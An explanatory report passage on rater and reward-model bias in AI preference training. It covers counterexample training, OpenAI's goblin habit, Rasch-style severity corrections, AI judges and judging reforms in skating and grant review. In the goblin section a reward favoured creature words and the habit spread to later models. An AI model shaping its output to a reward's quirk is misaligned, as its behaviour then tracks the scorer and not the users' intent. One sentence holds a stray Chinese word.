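Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by adding training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and still labeled that answer as rejected. For example, they would pair a clear answer with a jargon-filled rewrite of the weaker answer it had beaten, and mark the clear one as better. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples for each feature. For lists and jargon, they also included some ordinary comparisons.

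Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.7 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.0). Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −17.8 to +11.0. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, though both rises could be chance.

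The method can overcorrect because the answer with the feature loses in every counterexample, so the training loss keeps falling as the penalty grows, even past the level people would choose. Lists needed no correction, and the reward models already favored flattery less than people did, so penalizing it further moved them away from human opinion. A developer could avoid this by measuring people's preferences first, correcting only features on which the reward model clearly differs from people, and including examples in which the answer with the feature is the better one.

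Training on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the reward models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. The preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate. The researchers didn't train a language model with either the original or the repaired reward models, so their results don't show how much the biases or the repair would change a chatbot's writing.

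### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows a habit into finished models. After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed them. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. The increases didn't seem alarming, but both words became more common again with GPT-5.4.

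The second investigation divided the answers by the personality that users had selected. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. A general internet fashion for goblins would have produced a more even spread across personalities. But the Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which could explain part of the concentration without any fault in training.

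OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to examine the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks call for more goblins. But an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. Pairs that differ only in the creature word, like those in the study of jargon and vagueness, would have shown whether the reward favored the word itself. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

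The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so OpenAI also tracked creature words in samples without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. This is consistent with most goblin mentions still appearing under the Nerdy instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 100 to 300 per thousand answers with the instructions and from 1 to 3 without them, both rates would have tripled.

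OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. The model mentions goblins more often, developers reuse some of its outputs as example answers in later training, and the next model learns the word from them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The reused examples are a plausible reason, but OpenAI doesn't report comparing models trained with and without them.

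An outside experiment shows that a habit can spread even without reused outputs. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answers that always mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) for each model. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. When the prompt was playful, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, and the share of answers mentioning goblins was about 62 percentage points higher under it than under others. Across four trained habits, the習慣 tended to spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in a state closer to its default. These models learned from example answers instead of a reward, so the experiment supports the idea that habits can spread between personalities but doesn't reproduce what happened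 at OpenAI.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI's account, from April 2026, gives no results for a model trained entirely after the other changes.

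The goblin case is good evidence that a scorer's quirk can spread through a language model and into its successors, but not that a small pool of raters caused the quirk. OpenAI doesn't mention any human raters or explain how it built the Nerdy reward, which could have been a reward model fitted to people's choices or an AI judge following written criteria.

### What a complete chain would need

To trace a model's habit to a pool of raters, researchers need to know who the raters were and measure how much they prefer responses that show the habit. They also need to show that a reward model fitted to the raters' choices scores those responses higher, and that the habit grows in a language model trained with that reward model.

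*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of the phrase "rather than", covers more of these steps than the others, but with different systems. *Artificial Epanorthosis* had blamed raters for a related figure of speech, in which a writer corrects one claim with a stronger one, but acknowledged that it inferred this from research on single words. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues tested the link with data. They found that "rather than" was seven times as common in 2026 papers on language technology as in those from 2019. After adjustment for length, the odds of raters choosing an answer were 1.37 times as high in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and 1.24 times as high in HelpSteer3, if it contained the phrase. Four public reward models also gave higher scores to sentences with a "rather than" clause than to the same sentences with another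 clause of equal length.

The researchers then looked for the habit in Tülu 3 8B, an openly documented model with a saved copy from each stage of training. They had each copy write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For the 2026 titles, the phrase appeared 0.44 times per thousand words before preference training and 0.22 times after it. For the 2019 titles, the rate went from 0.04 to 0.09. The papers contained too few uses of the phrase for either change to mean much, but there is no sign of the expected rise. Tülu's preference data was labelled by GPT-4o, whose preference for the phrase was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.09. A model trained on the HelpSteer raters' choices might behave differently.

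| Habit | Raters or graders | Their affinity | Reward model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overused words | Study participants in place of the original raters | Weak evidence, and none for "delve" | Not tested | More frequent after training |
| Jargon | Original raters not identified | Slight imbalance in the training data | Dislikes it less than people do | Not tested |
| Goblins | Not identified | Not reported | Reward favours creature words | More frequent, including in later models |
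| "Rather than" | HelpSteer's human raters | Odds of being chosen 1.24 to 1.37 times as high | Other reward models favour it | No clear rise in Tülu 3, which had other graders |

A developer with records of who made each choice could test whether raters' taste for a word passes through the reward model into the language model. All the raters would first judge the same pairs of responses, each pair differing only in that word, to measure how much each person likes it. The developer would then fit one reward model to raters who like the word and another to raters who don't, using the same prompts and equal numbers of labels, and train a copy of the same language model against each. If the first copy used the word more on new prompts, the raters' taste would be the likely cause. Any two reward models differ by chance, so the developer would also need to repeat the procedure with raters divided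 at random.

The developer could also test whether pool size matters by training a reward model on each of many random pools of 10 raters and many of 200, keeping the total number of labels the same. If raters contribute equally and the quirk comes mainly from chance in recruiting them, the bonus for the word should vary about 4.5 times as much among the small pools as among the large ones. Language models trained with the small pools' reward models should then differ more in how often they use the word.

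## Estimating each rater's severity and correcting for it

If the organizers of an exam or contest know who gave each mark, they can estimate how harsh each marker is and adjust the marks. Educational testing has a standard method for this, the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of an earlier model by Georg Rasch. The facets are whatever can affect a mark, such as the performance, the task and the marker.

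### How the model separates the marker from the performance

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the model as

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that a marker gives a performance the mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next mark down. The quality of the performance is θ, the difficulty of the task is δ, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from mark k − 1 to mark k. The marker's severity is α, which is positive for a harsh marker, so its sign is the reverse of the one in the earlier equation for a rater's liking.

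Take a speaking exam with ten equally hard tasks, each marked pass or fail. With only two marks and one level of difficulty, the formula reduces to log-odds of a pass = θ − α. Two examiners first mark the same large set of recordings, all about equally good. One passes 27% of them and the other 73%, which are log-odds of −1 and +1, so their severities differ by 2. If we set the average severity to zero, the harsh examiner has a severity of +1 and the lenient one −1. Each of them then examines one candidate:

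| Candidate | Examiner | Tasks passed | Log-odds | Examiner's severity | Estimated ability | Passes expected from an average examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Harsh | 5 of 10 | 0 | +1 | 1.00 | 7.3 |
| Ben | Lenient | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.59 | 3.6 |

Ben passed more tasks, but Ana ranks above him after the correction. With only ten tasks, the gap of 1.59 between them has a standard error of about 0.9, so the school still couldn't be sure that Ana speaks better.

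The model uses log-odds because a harsh examiner doesn't lower every candidate's marks by the same amount. One point of extra severity cuts a middling candidate's chance of passing from 50% to 27%, but an excellent candidate's only from 98% to 95%.

Subtracting a constant helps only if the examiner is equally severe with everyone. An examiner who is harsh on strong accents and generous to everyone else may have an average severity of zero. The model would then not adjust that examiner's marks, but they would fit it badly. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that users of Rasch models treat a poor fit as information about the markers or the questions, rather than adding terms to improve the fit.

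### Why markers have to overlap

Suppose the harsh examiner had marked only Ana's class and the lenient one only Ben's. If we add 1 to the harsh examiner's severity and 1 to the ability of everyone in Ana's class, every predicted probability stays the same. However many recordings the examiners marked this way, we could not tell whether the examiner was harsh or the class was weak.

A crossed design solves this without requiring every examiner to mark every candidate. If examiner A shares some candidates with B, and B shares others with C, we can compare A with C through B. The error grows with each link. If the A–B and B–C comparisons each have a standard error of 0.3, the comparison between A and C has a standard error of 0.42.

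Random assignment can partly replace overlap. If a computer distributes scripts at random, each marker's batch is equally good on average, so a low average mark suggests a harsh marker. But each marker needs a reasonably large batch. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* that if each assessor grades only one proposal, the model has to leave severity out.

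Even a perfect crossed design measures only how severe markers are relative to one another, so the example had to set their average severity to zero.

### Corrections in grant review

*Statistical analysis of the National Institutes of Health peer review system* (Johnson, 2008) fitted a related Bayesian model to scores for grant applications. The model started with assumptions about how much reviewers usually differ and updated them with the data. According to *Tackling peer review bias* (Gawrylewski), a news report from the time, Johnson used scores from about 14,000 reviewers in two rounds of review in 2005 and looked at how the scores changed after a group discussed each application. Some reviewers were consistently harsher than others and may have influenced the rest of their group.

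Johnson concluded that adjusting the scores would change 25% of the pool of funded applications. Two later descriptions of this figure suggest a larger effect. Gawrylewski writes that reviews of as many as 25% of all proposals were biased, and Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, say that reviewer bias in a set of 18,959 applications influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions. If NIH funds one application in five, replacing a quarter of the funded applications changes the outcome for 10% of all applications, with half losing funding and half gaining it.

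Small biases could also produce this figure. Pier's team found that reviewers can hardly rank strong applications, so many of those near the cutoff are almost tied, and a small adjustment is enough to reorder them. The figure doesn't show that the adjusted pool would be better, either. An NIH official told Gawrylewski that nobody knows the proposals' true merit, and credited Johnson with identifying this weakness himself.

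NIH doesn't appear to have adopted the model. Its officials said in 2008 that they were already working on other changes. In 2021 Heyard and colleagues described NIH as still averaging the panel's scores and converting the average to a percentile by comparing it with earlier rounds.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main research funder, adopted a correction. In Heyard and colleagues' model, a proposal's mark is the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the assessor's severity and noise. The model assumes in advance that about 95% of assessors are within one point of the average on a six-point scale, which prevents an assessor from being rated extremely harsh after only two or three votes.

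The model then ranks the proposals by expected rank, which is one plus the sum of every other proposal's probability of being better. If there are three proposals, and the model gives a 40% chance that B is better than A and a 10% chance that C is, A's expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. Heyard and colleagues suggest that if the model can't clearly place some proposals above or below the funding line, the funder should draw lots among them. They tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 applications and had money for seven. The method selected five for funding, rejected five, and left the other four to a lottery for the last two grants.

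Heyard and colleagues tested the ranking in a simulation with ten panel members and 50 proposals whose true order they knew. The typical error was 2.08 places with simple averages and 1.93 with the basic version of their model. The gain is small because most members voted on most proposals. If everyone votes on everything, a harsh member lowers every average equally and the order stays the same. But suppose one of ten members marks two points lower than the others and can't vote on one proposal because the applicant is a colleague. That proposal gains 0.2 points over all the others.

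The funder gives this as one of its reasons for using the model. SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* explains that averages can mislead because members miss votes over conflicts of interest and some are reluctant to give high marks. According to the University of Zurich's Center for Reproducible Science, SNSF introduced the ranking, combined with a lottery, in 2022. SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* says that the procedure, which includes the ranking, covers all but a few of the foundation's funding schemes.

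Each rater sees only a tiny fraction of the AI answers, so far more scores are missing than in a Swiss panel's votes. Correcting for severity should therefore matter more for these scores, but severity is also harder to estimate because few raters score the same answers.

### PRISM, a dataset that identifies its raters

Correcting for severity requires knowing which scores came from the same person, and PRISM is one of the few public datasets of AI feedback that record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 people completed a survey about their background and how they wanted AI models to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 answers, or about 46 per person. Each score is labelled with an anonymous code for the person who gave it.

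The participants came from 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and matched samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. After the opening message, each participant continued with the model they had scored highest and scored two more of its answers at each turn.

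Raters wrote their own messages, so no two of them scored the same answer. As with examiners, this meant that nobody could tell a harsh rater from one who got bad answers by comparing raters' scores with each other. PEBS, a method by Raj, instead compares every rater's scores with the predictions of the same reward model. It treats a rater as harsh if their scores are regularly lower than predicted.

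### Estimating and shrinking a rater's offset

PEBS has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everybody's choices.
2. For each rater, fit the straight line that best predicts their scores from the reward model's: rater's score = slope × reward + offset. The offset reflects severity, and the slope reflects scale use.
3. Work out how much raters really differ. The fitted offsets vary partly by chance, so PEBS takes their variance and subtracts the part that chance would produce. It does the same for the slopes.
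4. Pull each rater's offset and slope towards the pool average, more strongly when the rater has given few scores.

The last step is called shrinkage. The share of a rater's own estimate that survives it is

weight = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + sampling variance)

Suppose a rater has an offset of +12 estimated from six scores, so the rater appears to score 12 points higher than the average person would. Individual scores scatter around the rater's line with a standard deviation of 20, so the sampling variance of the offset is about 20²/6, or 66.7. If the true offsets vary between raters with a variance of 100, the weight is 100/166.7 = 0.6, and PEBS shrinks the offset to +7.2. With 60 scores, the same estimate would shrink only to +11.3.

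Raj's estimates for PRISM are close to these invented numbers: a between-rater variance of 115.7 and a scatter of 23.5. A rater with 46 scores would keep about 90% of their own offset, so shrinkage changes little for a typical participant. The results reflect this:

| How PEBS or its rivals predict a rater's scores | Typical error, out of 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
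| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from knowing how high each person tends to score. Correcting only these offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and this gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. Correcting the slopes as well added about one percentage point.

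The 8.58% is also somewhat inflated, because the method could learn from one answer in a conversation and predict the score of another in the same conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the reduction was 5.88%. *P-GenRM* did better on that test, with 8.13%, but it has to match each user to a group of similar people while the system is running. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. With about three scores per person, it did worse overall than a single line fitted to everyone, and it needed at least five to do better.

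PEBS measures a participant's severity against a reward model's scores, so errors in those scores can distort the estimate. If a participant asked about a subject on which the models wrote badly and the reward model scored the answers too high, PEBS would wrongly record the participant as harsh. A developer collecting new data could avoid this error by asking everyone to score the same 20 answers along with their own conversations.

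### Failures on some base models

PEBS failed badly in some other tests. Raj trained reward models to predict how coherent an answer was, starting from four language models. With shrinkage, the error fell by 42% for Microsoft's Phi-3, but rose by 171% for Meta's Llama 3 8B and by 110% for Yi 1.5 34B. The error also fell for a Mistral model, but that could have been chance. In the two failures, the reward models gave nearly all answers similar scores, though Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures.

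These tests are weak evidence about human raters, because the dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters. Raj instead treated the five qualities that people had scored, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, where the raters were real people, the method helped each of three reward models on both datasets. One of the three was a smaller Llama model, so the failures don't seem to affect every model of that kind.

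A failure on MultiPref is more relevant to preference data because its raters chose between answers on a five-point scale instead of scoring each one. Raj's formula predicted that correcting for severity would reduce error by 18%, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. The formula assumes that scores vary smoothly around each rater's average, which poorly describes choices on a five-point scale.

### Why accuracy on pairs doesn't change

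PEBS doesn't change accuracy on pairs, which stayed at 0.6834, because a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 60 and 50, and a rater's line has a slope of 0.8 and an offset of +12. The predicted scores are 60 and 52, so the first answer still scores higher. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't change the measured accuracy.

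The slopes can still change how confident a prediction is. Raj reports that the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, though it hardly changed for the median pair. This improvement must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels out when one rater scores both answers, although Raj attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

Correcting for severity therefore helps only when scores from different raters are used together. For instance, a developer might keep every answer that scored above 70 as a training example. Without a correction, the examples would include mediocre answers scored by generous raters and leave out good ones scored by harsh raters.

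### Correcting a preference for a declared feature

Affinities don't cancel in pairs, so they need a different correction. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, built one for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The developer first declares a feature, such as length. Each rater then gets a number for how much they favour it. In the notation used earlier, rater j picks answer A over B with probability

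1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = r(A) − r(B) + cⱼ·[f(A) − f(B)]

Here f is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and cⱼ is the rater's affinity. Training estimates the affinities together with the language model.

A rater with an affinity of 1 for long answers will pick a long answer over an equally good short one 73% of the time. Ordinary training would widen the score gap between the two answers until it reached 1. Under BA-DPO, the rater's affinity already accounts for that 73%, so the score gap stays at zero and the language model learns nothing about length from this rater.

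As with the examiners, the raters have to overlap, and we can learn from the votes only how they differ. If we raise every rater's affinity for long answers by 1 and lower the reward for long answers by 1, the predicted choices stay the same, so we can't tell from the votes whether long answers are better or every rater is biased towards them. At β = 0.1, moving a shared preference of 0.2 from the raters' affinities into the reward multiplies the finished model's odds of giving a long answer by 7.4, but doesn't change the fit to the votes.

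Someone has to choose the level of the shared preference. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was before training, but a developer can also set a target, such as having the feature in half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice a "normative decision" that can't be made from the labels.

The researchers first tested BA-DPO on 60 simulated raters with known biases. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and made the raters favour some names. Ordinary DPO raised the model's use of the favoured kind of name from 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that increase. On MultiPref, which has real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in answer length that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. Part of the remaining increase may be there because the researchers counted an answer as long only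 if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one, so the correction would miss a preference for slightly longer answers.

BA-DPO gives each rater a numerical affinity, but the finished model depends mostly on the average affinity. The language model's input doesn't identify the rater, so the model can't learn the differences between raters. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated each rater's affinity independently, the average moved too slowly during training, because each vote updated only one rater's affinity. Estimating a shared average plus individual differences worked better. A simpler version uses a single affinity for the whole pool and doesn't require knowing who the raters were.

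The method corrects only for features that a developer thinks to declare. When the simulated raters had two biases and the researchers declared only one, the undeclared bias stayed in the model and the correction removed only part of the declared one. A developer could easily declare length or bullet points, but few would have thought to declare mentions of goblins before users complained about them.

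### The severity of AI judges

Several studies from 2026 apply Rasch models to AI judges. A study by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish instead uses a Rasch model to correct human labels in AI development.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, at least three times each. The exam is marked out of 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Yet the judges' correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with human marks, so a developer who checks only correlations would consider these judges interchangeable. On a set of English essays, the judges' average scores spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

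Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each from a single company, and found a significant shift in every pair, the largest being 133 points. Three of the pairs were upgrades of Anthropic's Claude models. A school that switched versions between two equally good classes could therefore see scores drop by 133 points because of the switch alone. An AI developer who scores one month's model with an old judge and the next month's with a new one could likewise mistake a change in the judge's severity for a change in the model's quality.

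The remedy is to have every judge score a fixed set of essays that people have already marked, and then subtract the difference between the judge's scores and the human marks. These anchor essays serve the same purpose as the shared recordings in the speaking exam. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 of them removed most of the error that this method can remove, and that the false drop of 133 points shrank to almost nothing. Rescoring 20 essays after each update caught four of the five shifts, though catching the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them steadier but no closer to the human marks.

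Anchoring removes a judge's average error but not its disagreements about particular essays. The human marks are a rough standard because they came from practice websites that don't identify their markers, though this doesn't affect the gaps between judges. In English, rewording the instructions changed which judges were harshest, so a correction made with one prompt may not work with another.

To compare AI judges with people on hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale that earlier researchers had built from 11,143 people's ratings of 50,070 comments. Severity here means reluctance to call a comment hateful. Across a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to be more reluctant (a correlation of 0.52). A scale built only from the nine models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale.

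But on questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models sometimes had a lower threshold for a stronger option, such as "strongly agree", than for the weaker one next to it. The models still agreed well with one another on these questions, so checking agreement wouldn't have revealed the problem. Correcting for severity wouldn't fix it, because the fault is in how the models use the scale.

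In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined what remains after such a correction. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to the ratings of 17 AI judges, then measured how far each summary's marks were from the models' predictions. The quality estimates from people and AI judges had a correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 with only human experts and larger AI judges. The leftover errors had a correlation of only 0.15 in the main comparison. AI judges had particular trouble deciding whether a summary was faithful to its article, while people had more trouble with coherence. Errors based on eight people are noisy, which lowers any correlation, but noise alone wouldn't explain why the two groups had trouble with different questions.

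### Does correction erase real disagreement?

Critics can object that these methods treat opinions as errors. A rater who gives low scores may have high standards, and one who prefers long answers may have good reasons.

Correcting for plain severity means subtracting a constant from all of a rater's scores, which leaves that rater's ranking of the answers intact. The correction can even give an unusual opinion more influence, because a high mark from someone who rarely gives one raises a proposal more than the same mark from a generous colleague. SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) tell panel members that they don't need to reach a consensus and describe varied votes as a condition for using the Bayesian ranking.

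The reply fails when the level of a score expresses the rater's opinion. Suppose two people rank ten requests identically by how harmful they are, but one scores seven of them above 50 and the other only three. If a developer trains a model to refuse everything above 50, the two disagree about four requests. Subtracting their offsets would make them agree on about five refusals, which neither of them wanted. PEBS keeps this difference when it predicts a person's harm ratings, because it adds the person's offset to the prediction. The difference is lost only if a developer uses the estimated offsets to put everyone on a common scale.

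A developer could tell a habit from an opinion by including a few requests that hardly anyone considers harmful, such as one for a cake recipe. A rater who gives the recipe 25 out of 100 for harm probably scores everything high. A rater who gives it 0 but scores borderline requests far above the average probably has a stricter view of harm, and the developer should not correct those scores.

Another risk, which Raj acknowledges, is that PEBS shrinks the estimated offsets of people from a minority group strongly towards the majority's if each person gives only a few scores. Suppose 50 members of a group all have a true offset of +12 and give six scores each. With the earlier example's settings, PEBS would estimate their average offset as +7.2, although their 300 scores together are plenty to show that it is close to +12. Shrinking each person towards the group's average would avoid this, but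 the developer would have to know which groups matter. In PRISM, age, region, education, politics and fluency in English had no significant effect on raters' offsets, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation. Raj recommends checking how the correction affects minority raters before using it for policy decisions.

The objection is strongest against removing a preference that the whole pool shares, as BA-DPO can. If every rater prefers longer answers because they are more complete, the correction removes a sound judgment about quality. More votes of the same kind won't show whether the preference is sound. A developer could instead give people a task, such as fixing a bicycle or filling in a tax form, give one group a long answer and another a short one, and see which group does better.

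## Rule changes in sport and grant review, and what followed

Statistical corrections adjust marks that judges have already given. Sports bodies and research funders have also changed their rules, hoping judges would mark differently in the first place. Each rule change allows a before-and-after comparison, but organizers tend to make several changes at once, often straight after a scandal, so the comparison rarely isolates the effect of one rule.

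### Hiding which judge gave which mark

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU), which governs figure skating, stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, explains that the effect was hard to predict because publishing names lets outsiders monitor judges but also lets judges who have traded votes check that their partners kept the bargain. The ISU hoped that judges who could secretly break such deals would stop making them.

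Zitzewitz reports in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014) that skating judges' biases grew by about 20% under anonymity. Because marks no longer carried judges' names, researchers could only compare panels with and without a judge from the skater's country. This comparison combines that judge's own favouritism with any help from colleagues. Liu and Shen's objection that federations send more judges as their skaters improve applies here too, but this habit could explain an increase in bias only if it became stronger after 2002.

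At the same time, the ISU also enlarged the panels, at least temporarily, and made the scoring more objective. Both changes should have limited one friendly judge's influence, so they don't obviously explain a rise in bias.

The ISU also began dropping the scores of three of the 12 judges at random. Zitzewitz points out that the average of the remaining nine is just the average of all 12 plus a random number. If the judges' totals for a performance have a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly today's figure for the longer programs, the random number has a standard deviation of

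4 × √(1/9 − 1/12) = 0.67 points

Removing judges by random draw adds noise without reducing bias, because the draw is as likely to remove a fair judge as a biased one. The statistician Jay Emerson noticed a case where the draw changed who won a medal.

The ISU ended anonymity after the 2015/16 season. Researchers can't use this change as the reverse test because the marks from the anonymous years still have no names attached. Liu and Shen's data start in 2016/17, and the compatriot premium was highest in the first two seasons they cover. Publishing names therefore didn't make judges neutral, but it did let researchers measure their bias.

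The equivalent in preference labelling is to record who made each choice. A developer can do this without publishing names by giving each rater a permanent code and letting only auditors link the codes to labels. This would protect raters from outside pressure, as the ISU wanted for its judges, while still allowing auditors to study their habits.

### Who picks the judges

As we saw, central selection in ski jumping favoured less biased judges, while selection by national federations in skating favoured more biased ones. Zitzewitz also found that ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at lesser competitions than at the top events, perhaps because they wanted to be picked for the Olympics. Skating judges showed more favouritism at lesser competitions, perhaps because their federations expected it.

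Zitzewitz also found that when a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges gave slightly lower marks, just enough to cancel the compatriot's favour. In skating, most of the benefit of having a compatriot judge came from higher marks by the other judges, though recent data give weaker evidence that they help in this way.

This compares two sports rather than one sport before and after a reform, and the sports differ in more than who selects the judges. In ski jumping, for instance, much of the score comes from the measured length of the jump, so judges have less influence on the result.

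Drawing panels by lot doesn't appear to reduce the compatriot premium either. Liu and Shen explain that for the biggest championships the ISU draws 13 federations at random for each discipline, but each federation then nominates its own judge. In their comparison across panels, the premium was 2.21% at these championships and the Olympics, against 1.86% in all competitions. The margins of error overlap, so the premium may not be larger at the top events.

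Developers usually leave recruitment to a data vendor, which keeps its contract if its raters' labels pass the developer's checks. This gives the vendor a reason to keep raters who agree with the checkers, even if the eventual users would not. The conflict of interest is stronger when the team that built a new model also hires the people who compare it with a rival, much like a national federation choosing the judges who score its own athletes. A separate group should do the hiring.

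### Reviews, suspensions and a falling premium

The compatriot premium in skating has fallen twice since judges' names returned. Liu and Shen give these averages, leaving out 2020/21, when the pandemic cut their sample to two competitions:

| Seasons | Average premium | Changes shortly before or during the first season |
|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 to 2017/18 | 2.43% | Judges' names return |
| 2018/19 to 2019/20 | 1.92% | Two judges suspended; reviewers must report suspected national bias at every competition; wider scale for grading jumps and other elements |
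| 2021/22 to 2025/26 | 1.44% | More detailed reviews; another judge suspended for a year |

Altogether the premium fell by 41%. The suspensions were for national bias, at the 2018 Olympics and the 2021 World Championships.

The more detailed reviews compare a judge's total for a skater with the same judge's totals for the two skaters who finished just above and the two who finished just below. A judge who is equally generous to everyone therefore doesn't stand out. But suppose a judge gives 190 points to her compatriot, who finished fifth, and 186 and 184 to the skaters who finished third and fourth. The reviewers would look more closely, because she scored her compatriot above two skaters who beat him.

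The timing of both drops fits the idea that judges hold back when they know someone is checking. But the first drop also coincided with the new grading scale. Judges used to grade each element from −3 to +3 and now use −5 to +5, so one extra grade for a compatriot went from a sixth of the range to a tenth. A judge who kept adding one grade out of habit could therefore look less biased.

The change of scale can't explain the second drop. Skating cut the number of component marks from five to three only in 2022/23, a season after the premium fell. The ISU also barred Russian and Belarusian skaters and officials in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. If judges from those countries had above-average premiums, their absence would have lowered the average for most of the last period.

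Liu and Shen also grouped the seasons after seeing the estimates, and with so few seasons, a steady decline can look like two steps. A sport whose rules didn't change over the same decade would be a useful comparison. Closer review is a plausible cause of much of the fall, but the data don't show how much.

Judges still favour skaters from their own country. Akabas, of the sports business site Sportico, found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programs at the 2026 Olympics scored their own country's skaters higher than the other judges did. If judges were fair, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The average gap was 1.93 points in the short programs and 3.34 in the long ones.

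Developers can review raters in a similar way if several people label the same pairs. The skating reviewers look for judges who disagree with the others in favour of their own country. A developer could check whether a rater disagrees with the others mainly when one answer is longer or appears on the left. Penalizing every disagreement would also punish raters for unusual but considered opinions, as the check on wine judges' correlations did.

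### Skating's reforms of 2026

At its June 2026 congress, the ISU (2026) announced that it would rank judges on accuracy, consistency and fairness. The company Maelstrom helped develop the system, which uses three seasons of marks from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges. From the 2026/27 season the ISU will use the rankings to appoint judges for the World Championships, and it plans to extend them to other major events later. In July, the ISU (2026) appointed Emilie Billow as its first head of officials for figure skating, responsible for training, evaluating and appointing judges. Skating is therefore moving towards the central selection that ski jumping already had.

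A ranking based on past marks will partly reward luck, which is one reason Liu and Shen declined to rank judges. Suppose half the variance in the premiums they estimated for individual judges is noise. The fifth of judges with the lowest estimates would have an average estimated premium of about zero, but their true average would be about 0.8%. Choosing only these judges would still halve the favouritism, but officials who expected none would see the judges apparently start to show more favouritism once appointed.

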